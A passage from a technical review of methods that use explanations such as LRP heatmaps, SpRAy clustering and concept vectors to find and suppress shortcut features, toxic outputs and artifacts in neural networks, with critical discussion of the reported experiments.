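Removing a class also depends on what is done to the selected neurons. When Chang and colleagues added random noise to them instead of silencing them, the CIFAR-10 network still recognised 95% of the class it was meant to forget, and its accuracy on the other classes dropped to 79%. On mini-ImageNet, Gaussian noise left 91% accuracy on the class to be forgotten and 0% on all the others.

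Class-specific pruning can also use measures other than relevance. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an earlier method described by Chang and colleagues, shrinks the weights that matter most to the data being forgotten, as measured by Fisher information, which is based on squared gradients. Chang and colleagues did not compare their method with this one or with choosing neurons at random, so their experiments don't show that relevance selects better than either.

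Zero accuracy on a class is also easy to achieve. The network only has to score some other class higher, which it can do while still detecting everything that distinguishes the forgotten one. Heatmaps for the edited MNIST network still picked out the main shape of the digit, and the edit left all the earlier layers unchanged. Accuracy doesn't show whether someone could recover the class from those layers.

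### Reducing toxic and repetitive text

Unlike a class, a behaviour such as toxic language has no output unit of its own, so someone has to define it through examples. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did this for OPT, an openly released family of language models. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which is known to provoke insults, profanity and prejudice, and scored the model's responses from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The 93 prompts whose responses scored at least 0.9 became the unwanted set. For the general set, they drew 128 passages at random from C4, a large collection of web text.

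They then computed relevance with the epsilon rule, using an extension of LRP for attention layers, and ranked the neurons by the differential score. They removed neurons only from the first of the two layers in each feed-forward block. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total in those layers, lowered the average toxicity of the responses. General performance hardly changed, as measured by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next word.

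A similar edit made the model repeat itself less. The unwanted set was 53 prompts that had caused repetition, and the edit removed about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers. In both tasks, deleting much less had little effect, while deleting much more damaged the model.

These results are encouraging but weaker than the class-removal results. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues graph the fall in toxicity but do not state its size, and the effect varied between prompts. Their prompt-by-prompt comparison uses the same 93 prompts they used to select the neurons, so it does not test whether the improvement carries over to new prompts. They also chose those prompts for their extreme scores, so if the model samples its responses at random, a second run would probably give a lower average score even without pruning.

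The choice of the two sets is also difficult, because prompts that provoke toxic replies differ from random web text in subject and style as well as in toxicity. A neuron that responds to any mention of religion or sex could score as "toxic", and deleting it might make the model worse at discussing these subjects politely. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles would detect this damage poorly. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that reliable correction needs examples that isolate the behaviour without overlapping with general abilities. Comparing toxic and polite replies to similar prompts would come closer to isolating it.

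Wanda was the better score for compression, but LRP was better for correction. When Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B, the model averaged 55.9% accuracy on a set of language tasks with Wanda and 54.7% with LRP. LRP reduced toxicity and repetition more reliably than either Wanda or gradients. They found that LRP concentrates high scores on fewer weights, while Wanda spreads them over weights that are large and active in general. Concentrated scores are more useful for finding the parts of a model that serve one task.

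### Damping shortcuts that nobody has noticed

The differential score requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a user who downloads a trained network may not have. For instance, the network may rely on a copyright tag, but if the user's own images contain no tags, every heatmap looks reasonable. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses this case with Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM). The user checks and approves the explanations for a small set of examples, and the method then weakens the parts of the network that were not needed for those examples.

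Let $\mathcal R(x, \theta)$ be the explanation of the prediction for input $x$ by a network with weights $\theta$. EGEM looks for new weights that preserve the approved explanations and otherwise make the network as unresponsive as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E\big[\, \lVert \mathcal R(x,\theta) - \mathcal R(x,\theta_{\text{old}}) \rVert^2 + \Omega_x(\theta) \,\big].$$

The average $\mathbb E$ runs over the approved examples. The term $\Omega_x$ measures exposure, which is how strongly the network can react to variations in its input, including variations the examples do not contain.

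This objective is too hard to optimise for a whole network, so Linhardt and colleagues solve it one layer at a time. In LRP and some related methods, the relevance that unit $j$ passes to unit $i$ has the form $x_i w_{ij} d_j$ in the simplest case, where $d_j$ stands for everything that comes from the later layers. Treating $d_j$ as fixed gives a separate problem for each weight:

$$\min_{w_{ij}} \; \mathbb E\big[ (x_i w_{ij} d_j - x_i w_{ij}^{\text{old}} d_j)^2 + \lambda\, (w_{ij} d_j)^2 \big].$$

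The first term keeps the unit's contribution where it was. The second pulls the weight towards zero, with a strength set by $\lambda$. It doesn't contain the activation $x_i$, so it also acts on units that stay silent on all the approved examples. Setting the derivative to zero, and assuming that $x_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, gives

$$w_{ij} = c_i\, w_{ij}^{\text{old}}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\mathbb E[x_i^2]}{\mathbb E[x_i^2] + \lambda}.$$

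With $\lambda = 1$, a unit whose squared activation averages 9 has its outgoing weights scaled to 90% of their original size. If the average is 0.1, they are scaled to about 9%, and if the unit is never active, they become zero. The pruning is soft because it shrinks most weights without removing them.

This final rule no longer includes a relevance score. A unit that is active on the approved examples keeps its weights even if it contributed nothing to the predictions. The explanations influence the edit mainly by helping the user decide whether the examples are sound.

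Damping single units works poorly when one unit responds to both the horse and the tag. Linhardt and colleagues therefore added a version called PCA-EGEM. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in a layer's activation space along which the approved examples vary most. PCA-EGEM expresses the activations in these directions, damps the directions with little variation by the same formula, and converts the result back. This can weaken a shortcut even if it uses neurons that are active on the approved examples, provided that it activates them in a combination that is rare in those examples.

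To test both versions, Linhardt and colleagues used networks with known shortcuts and gave each method up to 700 clean, correctly classified images per class. They then pasted the artifact onto every test image, whatever its class. They had to set the damping strength without seeing the artifact, so they chose the strongest setting that lowered validation accuracy on clean data by no more than 5%.

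- **MNIST:** 70% of the training images of the digit 8 had a small mark in one corner. With the mark on all test images, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy. After EGEM or PCA-EGEM the mark made almost no difference, although other methods that used the clean images also came close.
- **Skin lesions:** Coloured patches appeared in 1.5% of the training images of one harmless type of mole. PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on patched images by more than ten percentage points, but it did not remove the effect completely.
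- **ImageNet cartons:** About 44% of the carton images carried a watermark and web address. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in two of three tasks, and ordinary retraining on clean images won the third.
- **ImageNet mountain bikes:** Grey frames surrounded 2.8% of the images. No method did better than the unedited network on framed images. The shortcut was weak, and the accuracy lost to damping may have outweighed the gain.

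In the skin-lesion test, retraining on patch-free images improved accuracy on clean images but did not change accuracy on patched ones, because the clean images provided no training signal to change the network's response to patches. EGEM reduces unused responses directly. Since it can only reduce sensitivity, it cannot teach the network a new shortcut from the small clean set.

The clearest gain came from a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Linhardt and colleagues appended the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, chance level. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 88.8% with the sentence and 90.1% without it, so the edit lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.3 points. The shortcut developed from the model's existing response to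 "fine", one of the pieces into which it splits "unrefined". No shortcut developed when "unrefined" was left out of the sentence.

The method cannot distinguish a hidden shortcut from a valid feature that the approved examples happen to lack. Linhardt and colleagues tested it on celebrity portraits with a network that detected blond hair. They approved 200 examples per class, choosing positive examples whose explanations fell mainly on the hair. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. PCA-EGEM weakened that response, and the network then detected more of the blond people among men and among people wearing neckties. It detected fewer among people in hats and in blurred pictures, where hair is hard to see and the network had relied on indirect cues that the edit removed. Such losses are more likely when the set of approved examples is small, and in most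 of the tests clean accuracy fell when fewer images were available.

### Removing text features from an image encoder

Many current classifiers use a general-purpose image encoder that someone else trained without class labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues show in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) that such encoders can pass a shortcut on to every classifier built on them. They examined CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, and used an extension of LRP to explain why it represents two images as similar. For two pictures of garbage trucks, much of the similarity came from a text logo in the lower left corner.

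They then removed the feature maps that responded most strongly to text from an early layer of CLIP. A classifier for eight kinds of truck, built on the encoder, gave these accuracies in percent:

| Encoder | Original images | Logo added to every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| CLIP without the text-responsive maps | 85.2 | 85.0 |

The edit removed almost all of the logo's effect without harming performance on this task. Correcting the encoder also means that people who build on it don't have to repeat the repair. But reading text is a shortcut in only some of the encoder's many uses. A model that identifies a shop from its sign, for example, should use the text. Kauffmann and colleagues report accuracy after the removal only for trucks, so the edit's effect on tasks that depend on text is unknown.

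Pruning also cannot supply a feature that the encoder lacks. Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, represented pictures of fish as similar because of the people holding them, and hardly responded to the fish. Accuracy for Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% in a test restricted to images with people and rebalanced across classes. Deleting the features for people would leave a classifier built on such an encoder with little information for recognizing fish.

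Kauffmann and colleagues applied the same idea to the input of systems that detect manufacturing defects. The detectors relied on fine, high-frequency detail that disappeared when a smoother method was used to resize the images. One detector missed 4% of defects before this change and 26% after it. Adding a blur layer in front of the detector to filter out that detail kept its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, at 0.93 after the change, compared with 0.80 without the blur.

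### Units that serve several purposes

All these methods work best when the unwanted behaviour depends on a few units that do little else. The text-responsive maps in CLIP come close to this, and so does the corner mark in MNIST. Linhardt and colleagues also tested MNIST networks with three other shortcuts: a blur, a colour shift, and a missing lower part of the digit. For each shortcut, they measured whether adding it to an image changed activations mainly in a few units or across many. The corner mark caused the most concentrated changes. Plain EGEM, which damps units one at a time, worked for that mark but lost accuracy with the other three shortcuts. PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high in every case. The network evidently did not need the other shortcuts either, but they did not correspond to individual units.

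Chang and colleagues state that the sets of highly relevant neurons for different classes overlap. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had ten classes each, yet removing one class meant pruning 20% to 25% of a layer's neurons, at least twice the 10% that an equal split would give it. The other classes lost only about a percentage point of accuracy, so they must have had enough spare neurons. In these cases, the removal looked clean more because the networks had redundant neurons than because each class used separate ones. The same edit might reduce accuracy on the other classes more in a network with less spare capacity, such as an already compressed one.

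Evidence from language models is less favourable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It reports that importance cannot be traced to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel one another. It also finds that importance for reasoning is inseparable from importance in general. The differential score would do little to isolate an ability like that, because units with high relevance for the target would also have high relevance for everything else. Pruning with one common choice of attribution target destroyed reasoning accuracy while perplexity barely changed. The toxicity experiment may have missed similar damage, since stable perplexity was its main evidence that the rest of the model was unharmed.

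Toxic language may be easier to isolate than reasoning, since it involves a narrower vocabulary. Deleting 100 neurons lowered average toxicity, which shows that those neurons contributed to it, but others may too. PCA-EGEM works with directions instead of units, so it doesn't need a shortcut and valid features to occupy separate units, but it can separate them only if they vary along different directions. Where they overlap, Linhardt and colleagues expect damping either to reduce accuracy on clean data or to leave the shortcut in place.

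## How is an artifact found and described before it is removed?

EGEM can weaken a shortcut without anyone knowing what it is. Most other corrections, including ClArC, need a description of the artifact and a set of images known to contain it. Searching by hand is slow, because a class may have thousands of images and each heatmap explains only one. Concept directions don't solve this, since someone has to think of a concept before testing for it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in their work on the horse photographs. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps so that a person can judge whole groups at once.

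### Grouping similar heatmaps

SpRAy relies on the idea that a network's heatmaps look alike when its reasons are alike. For each class, the procedure is:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image, usually with LRP. Shrinking the heatmaps speeds up the later steps and can make the result more robust.
2. Build a graph that links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight for similarity.
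3. Use the graph to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, called its spectral embedding.
4. Cluster the heatmaps by these coordinates and plot them in two dimensions.
5. Look at the images in each cluster and decide whether the network used a valid feature or an artifact.

Delzer and Bender give a common choice for the weight of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

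The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and pairs without a link get a weight of zero. The coordinates come from the graph Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each heatmap's weights. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues each give one coordinate.

If heatmaps of tagged horses were linked only to one another, and heatmaps of untagged horses were too, the graph would consist of two separate pieces and $L$ would have two zero eigenvalues. All the heatmaps in one piece would share the same coordinates, which would differ from those of the other piece. Real graphs have some links between the groups, so the separation is less clean. The method can still find groups with curved or elongated shapes, which simpler clustering methods often split.

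### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

In the original procedure, a person estimated the number of clusters in each class by looking at its eigenvalues. This is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Anders and colleagues ranked the classes with an automatic separability score. It uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. For a single coordinate, the ratio is

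$$\frac{\sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} (x_i - \mu_k)^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $C_k$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. Clusters at {0, 2} and {10, 12} give 50/4 = 12.5, while clusters at {0, 2} and {3, 5} give only 4.5/4 ≈ 1.1. With several coordinates, the analysis looks for the directions that separate the clusters best. The score for a class, $\tau$, is the average over several clusterings of its heatmaps.

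In a VGG-16 network, the class "laptop" had an unusually high score. Many of the laptop pictures showed the same computer, rendered from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. Anders and colleagues also found the logo on garbage trucks, the grey borders around mountain bikes, and two watermarks on cartons, one of which appeared in many other classes. To recognize stoles, the network used the heads of the mannequins wearing them.

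A high score doesn't always indicate an artifact. For swimming trunks, Anders and colleagues divided the heatmaps into 32 clusters and left out each in turn to see which contributed most to the score. The top two clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The artifact, men's bare upper bodies, was in the third. It also separated best in an intermediate layer, whereas the laptops and grey borders separated best in the heatmaps of the input. SpRAy can use relevance from any layer, but the best layer depends on the artifact, which the user has not yet found.

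To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a class with an artifact scores higher than one without, which is 0.5 at chance level. The AUC was high within the top 20 but close to chance in the other two samples. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of an artifact, but that a low score does not rule one out.

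The result for the random sample weakens the first of these conclusions, because the sampled classes should cover the whole range of scores. However, few of them had artifacts, so that estimate is imprecise. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as an artifact. The score is useful for choosing which classes to inspect first, but it can't be used to rule out artifacts in a class.

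### Tests with planted artifacts

Anders and colleagues also tested SpRAy on ten versions of MNIST, one for each digit. In each version they coloured 20% of the images of one digit and left everything else white. They trained a small network on each version, then coloured all the validation images to see how far accuracy fell from its normal range of 98–99%.

For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30%, and SpRAy clearly separated the coloured images from the white ones. SpRAy missed the artifact for the digit 8, where the separability score was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured digits for an 8. The digit 1 had a high score, although colour caused comparatively little confusion. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the cue. The score therefore measures how distinct the heatmaps are, and this is only loosely related to how much harm the artifact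 does.

One could also skip the heatmaps and look for unusual activations. Spectral Signature, a method for detecting backdoors, finds the direction $v$ along which the activations of a class vary most. It then scores each image $x_i$ by its squared distance from the class average along that direction:

$$s_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar a) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Anders and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small grey patch. In the Clever Hans version, they added the patch to 25% of the aeroplane images. In the backdoor version, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled them as "aeroplane". The detector's AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor images but barely above 0.5 for the Clever Hans images.

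The backdoor images were mostly mislabelled cats, ships and other objects, so unlike the patched aeroplanes, they stood out from real aeroplanes even apart from the patch. The experiment shows that methods for finding backdoors can fail on ordinary artifacts. Anders and colleagues did not compare the two methods on these images, so the experiment does not show that SpRAy would have succeeded.

### Can explanations reveal an unexpected cue?

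Researchers who plant an artifact know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what the artifact is. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the marked class, and as normal if it changed at most 10%.

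Researchers tested four gradient-based heatmap methods, the concept test by Kim and colleagues, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew the cue and chose images that contained it, the heatmaps and the concept test detected tags and stripes but did worse with blur. To simulate an unknown cue, they used images without it and compared explanations from networks that depended on the cue with explanations from normal networks. No method reliably distinguished the two kinds of network. Heatmaps also wrongly suggested that normal networks depended on the cue.

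In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Of the explanations tested, only the concept test helped them notice spurious cues, and only when the cues were visible and participants had been warned that there might be some.

These results are strong evidence against inspecting heatmaps one by one, but they apply less directly to SpRAy. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or clustering. SpRAy compares many heatmaps with one another and uses the training images, some of which contain the artifact. A pattern that looks unremarkable in one heatmap may stand out when fifty others share it. This advantage disappears if none of the images in the collection contain the artifact.

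Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) offer some support for this reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network being explained depended on an artifact. With heatmaps for pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the artifact was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% to 90% of the time on images from the affected class that did not contain the artifact.

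Heatmaps can therefore contain information that people overlook. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on explanations from 70 networks that used the artifact and 70 that did not, and nobody has such examples for an unknown artifact. SpRAy doesn't need these examples, but the artifact has to form a visible cluster, and a person has to recognise what the heatmaps in that cluster have in common.

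### How accurate are the labels?

Once someone recognises an artifact in a cluster, they can label every image in that cluster as containing the artifact. Delzer and Bender checked such labels against the ground truth. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, split equally between two classes. In the symmetric versions, 10 images in class A and 490 in class B had the misleading feature. In the asymmetric versions, 250 images in class A and 10 in class B had it. The table shows the percentage of correct labels in each group SpRAy identified.

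| Dataset | Misleading feature | A without | A with | B without | B with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark background | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Dark background | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opaque watermark | 99.1 | 20.0 | 58.3 | 99.4 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | Colour cast from one hospital | 71.3 | 64.5 | 99.8 | 81.8 |
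| Ovarian follicles | Large size | 87.3 | 76.1 | 63.4 | 96.5 |

The labels for background brightness were nearly perfect. For watermark opacity, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels from either version of the dataset when gender was the misleading feature in a test for blond hair.

These tests were hard because the smallest groups made up only 1% of the dataset, whereas Anders and colleagues had coloured one image in five. Every face also had a watermark, which varied gradually from transparent to opaque. In the tissue samples, SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and in the blond-hair test it often grouped them by background colour. Both features happened to correlate with the labels, so they may have been real shortcuts, but they were not the ones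 Delzer and Bender wanted to find.

The successful results also required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many layers and settings. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily give better clusters. They doubt that someone who did not already know the misleading feature could have produced the same labels.

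### From labelled images to a direction

If some images are labeled, a user can fit a CAV for the artifact, usually by taking the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with and without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that these weights can point away from the artifact, because the classifier also uses unrelated signals to separate the images better.

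Suppose a tag raises the activation of one unit by 1, and brightness raises this unit and a second one equally. Because brightness varies from image to image, the first unit alone is an unreliable sign of the tag. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). But the tag changes the activations by (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the classifier's direction. Removing everything along the classifier's direction would change the tag's effect to (0.5, 0.5), leaving half of it in the first unit and adding the same amount to the second.

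Pahde and colleagues reverse the problem. Instead of predicting the label $t$ from the activations $a$, they ask how the activations change with the label:

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label. When the label is yes or no, this "pattern CAV" points along the difference between the average activations of the two sets of images. In the example it gives (1, 0) if both sets are equally bright on average. The pattern CAV also needs no tuning, while classifier weights depend on settings such as the strength of regularisation.

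To test this, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated artificial birds. In every convolutional layer of VGG-16, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights separated the images better. The researchers defined the true direction as the change in activations when the concept is added to an image. This somewhat favours the pattern CAV, which estimates the average of that change, but it is the appropriate definition for removing an artifact's effect. They suggest that classifier weights may be better for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

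The bird images provided a more independent test. A single body part determined each class, so the networks had to use it. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave the maximum sensitivity to these parts. Classifier weights did not, and in some cases they wrongly identified a wing as evidence against the class it determined.

Both kinds of CAV can capture differences between classes along with the artifact. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend calculating the direction from images of one class. In their symmetric datasets, 98% of the images with the misleading feature belong to class B, compared with 2% of the images without it. If the effects of the artifact and the class add up, a pattern CAV based on all the images would contain the artifact plus 96% of the difference between the classes. Suppressing that direction would also remove much of what the network needs to tell the classes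 apart.

Using one class avoids this but leaves very few images on one side of the comparison, so errors in their labels matter a great deal. If the watermark's opacity is treated as either high or low, 6 of the 30 images in class A that SpRAy labels as having an opaque watermark really do, as do about 4 of the 470 it labels as having a transparent one. The difference between the two groups' averages would contain only 19% of the watermark's effect, along with anything that the 24 images mislabelled as opaque have in common. The same calculation gives about 58% in class B, so the choice of class can decide whether the CAV represents the watermark or something else.

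## How does Class Artifact Compensation suppress an artifact?

With a CAV, a researcher can change how strongly an artifact appears in a network's activations without editing the image. Anders and colleagues used this idea to build two versions of Class Artifact Compensation. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artifact from every image's activations as they pass through the network. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to training images of every class and trains the network further, so that the artifact no longer predicts any one class.

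### The formula behind both methods

Let $x$ be the activations of one layer for one image, and let $v$ be the artifact's CAV, scaled to length 1. The part of $x$ that lies along the artifact's direction is $vv^T x$. Both methods replace this part with the corresponding part of a reference point $z$:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^T)\,x + vv^T z .$$

Because $v^T v = 1$, multiplying by $v^T$ gives $v^T h(x) = v^T z$. Every image therefore ends up with the same value along $v$, and everything perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula as the smallest change to $x$ that makes its value along $v$ equal to $v^T z$.

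In P-ClArC, $z$ is the average activation of clean images, so an image with a tag gets the value that is typical of images without one. The formula becomes an extra layer in the network, and no retraining is necessary. For a single output with weights $w$ and bias $b$, Anders and colleagues show that the extra layer has the same effect as new weights and a new bias:

$$w' = (I - vv^T)\,w, \qquad b' = b + w^T v v^T z .$$

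The new weights have no component along $v$, so the output cannot depend on that direction. Clean images should hardly be affected, but only if all other concepts are perpendicular to $v$ and clean images all have about the same value along $v$.

In A-ClArC, $z$ is the average activation of images that contain the artifact, so the same formula inserts the artifact. Anders and colleagues expect insertion to be easier to model than removal, since an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. During further training, they apply the formula to randomly chosen images from all classes and keep the true labels. Delzer and Bender point out that this method cannot work without retraining, because the unchanged network would assign the altered images to the class in which the artifact originally appeared. Training corrects these errors by reducing the network's response to the artifact.

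This training updates only the layers after the inserted formula. The earlier layers stay frozen because $v$ and $z$ describe the artifact in the activations those layers produce. If the earlier layers changed, a real watermark might activate a different direction while the formula kept inserting the old one. The later layers would then learn to ignore a direction that no longer represented the watermark.

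### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network classifies an image as a horse when the score $2x_1 + x_2$ is positive. A copyright tag raises $x_1$, and $x_2$ carries valid evidence. The reference point $z$ is 0. An image of a car with a tag has activations (3, −1) and a score of 5, so the network classifies it as a horse.

If the CAV is exactly right, $v = (1, 0)$, and the projection sets $x_1$ to zero. The car's score falls to −1, which is correct. A horse without a tag, at (0, 1), keeps its score of 1.

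Suppose that the CAV is $(0.8, 0.6)$, about 37 degrees off the correct direction. The car's value along $v$ is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$. Subtracting $1.8v$ moves the car to (1.56, −2.08), where its score is still positive. The clean horse moves to (−0.48, 0.64), where the network no longer classifies it as a horse.

| Image | Original score | Score with $v = (1, 0)$ | Score with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ |
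|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a tag, (3, −1) | 5 | −1 | 1.04 |
| Horse without a tag, (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.32 |

The new weights explain both errors. The misaligned projection changes the score to $0.24x_1 - 0.32x_2$, which removes 88% of the weight on the tag but also makes the weight on the valid evidence negative, so that evidence now counts against "horse".

Misalignment of this size is realistic. Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to computer-generated pictures of birds and measured how the activations of a ResNet-18 changed. They compared these changes with several CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0.8 for the misaligned CAV above. A pattern CAV from pairs of images that differed only in the box scored 0.82, one from ordinary training images scored 0.56, and the weights of a linear classifier scored at most 0.10. Even a perfect average direction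 would score below 1, because the box changes each picture differently and sometimes covers the beak. In a real layer with hundreds of units, part of the error may fall on directions that the later layers don't use.

### Retraining with the artifact added

Anders and colleagues first tested A-ClArC on MNIST networks trained with 20% of the images of one digit in colour. They trained these networks for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with 20% of the images of every digit in that colour. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 99% before and after. When every test image was coloured, some of the original networks fell to about 10% accuracy because they assigned nearly every image to the artifact's class. The retrained networks stayed close to their normal accuracy. This was an easy case because the researchers could reproduce the artifact exactly instead of estimating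 it.

On ImageNet they used a VGG-16 and 100 of the classes. For each artifact they fine-tuned one copy of the network with the artifact pasted into other classes and a control copy on unmodified images. They then pasted the artifact into every validation image:

- **Clear gain:** the Chinese watermark on cartons, and the cutting pattern printed over pictures of jigsaw puzzles. The control collapsed on the jigsaw pattern, while the corrected network kept an accuracy of about 50%.
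- **Slight gain:** the mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.
- **Little or no gain:** the watermark in the corner of garbage truck pictures, a small watermark on cartons, and rounded corners on pictures of stoles. These artifacts hardly affected the control either.

Accuracy on the original images did not visibly drop in any of these tests. Many artifacts have no fixed set of pixels to paste, so Anders and colleagues repeated the experiment with CAVs at the input and at intermediate layers 4 and 10. During fine-tuning, they mixed the CAV into the activations of half the images. When they then added the CAV to every validation image's activations, the corrected networks did far better than the controls. At the best layer for each artifact, the corrected networks were almost as accurate as they were on unaltered images. Correction worked best at the input for the jigsaw pattern and at layer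 10 for the mannequin heads, which suggests that more complex artifacts need a deeper layer.

The same CAV was used for training and testing, so these accuracies show only that training had made the network insensitive to that direction. The researchers used LRP heatmaps to check whether the direction represented the artifact. For three of the four artifacts, relevance moved away from the part of the picture containing the artifact. The fourth, a coloured pattern on ocarinas, kept some of its relevance despite good results in the accuracy test.

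### Projection without retraining

P-ClArC also made the MNIST networks more accurate on coloured digits, although the results varied by digit. The researchers coloured the images themselves, so the test did not depend on the CAV being right. Projecting out a random direction instead lowered accuracy considerably, so the choice of direction mattered.

For photographs, Anders and colleagues again simulated each artifact by adding its CAV to the activations. They tested the mannequin heads from the stole pictures and artifacts in two other datasets. ISIC 2019 contains pictures of skin lesions, in which colourful band-aids appear only beside ordinary moles (melanocytic naevi), so a network may use a band-aid as evidence that a lesion is harmless. Adience contains faces, and a VGG-16 trained on it to classify gender used shirt collars as evidence for "male". The table gives average scores for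 ImageNet, over validation images from 100 classes including "stole", and average predicted probabilities for the other two datasets.

| Dataset and layer | Output | Unaltered | CAV added | CAV added, then projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, layer 4 | True class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC 2019, input | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | "Mole" | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
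| ISIC 2019, layer 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| | "Mole" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Adience, layer 10 | "Female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| | "Male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The recovery in the last column does not by itself show that $v$ represents the artifact. Since $h(x + cv) = h(x)$ for any $c$, the projection undoes a shift along $v$ whether or not $v$ represents the artifact. In the ISIC results, adding the CAV at the input made "mole" less likely, so the CAV evidently did not capture what the network associated with moles, yet the projection still restored most of the original probabilities. At layer 10, by contrast, adding the CAV made the network label almost everything a mole.

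Heatmaps of three mole pictures with band-aids supported the choice of layer 10. After the projection at that layer, relevance fell on the band-aids and rose on the moles. After the projection at layer 4, it also fell on two of the moles. Anders and colleagues do not report accuracy on malignant lesions with band-aids, where the shortcut would be dangerous. They also measured the probabilities on the whole training set.

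On Adience the projection overcorrected, making "female" 11 points more likely than in the unaltered images. The heatmaps suggest that the CAV represented more than collars, because uncovered ears also lost relevance. The researchers had computed the CAV from pictures of men, since few women in the dataset wear collars. It was less reliable on women, and sometimes registered a pearl necklace or the outline of long hair as a collar.

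The projection at layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and 3.1% of its errors on women. It also spoiled 0.4% of the correct answers for men and 0.9% of those for women. The original network was right 94% of the time, so it had many more correct answers to spoil than errors to correct. If errors and images were evenly split between men and women, the projection would correct about three images in every thousand and spoil about six. Overall accuracy fell. Even a successful correction should lose some accuracy, because collars also help the network classify the test images. Only accuracy by group could distinguish this expected loss from real damage.

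Projection also depends on having images that isolate the artifact. For example, all the stole pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, and at layer 10 the correction took relevance away from the stole and gave more to the corners. Even with a good CAV, Anders and colleagues do not expect P-ClArC to improve performance on new data, because the network has no chance to learn other features to replace the artifact. They see it mainly as a way to estimate fairly how well a network performs without relying on the artifact.

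### Damage to valid features

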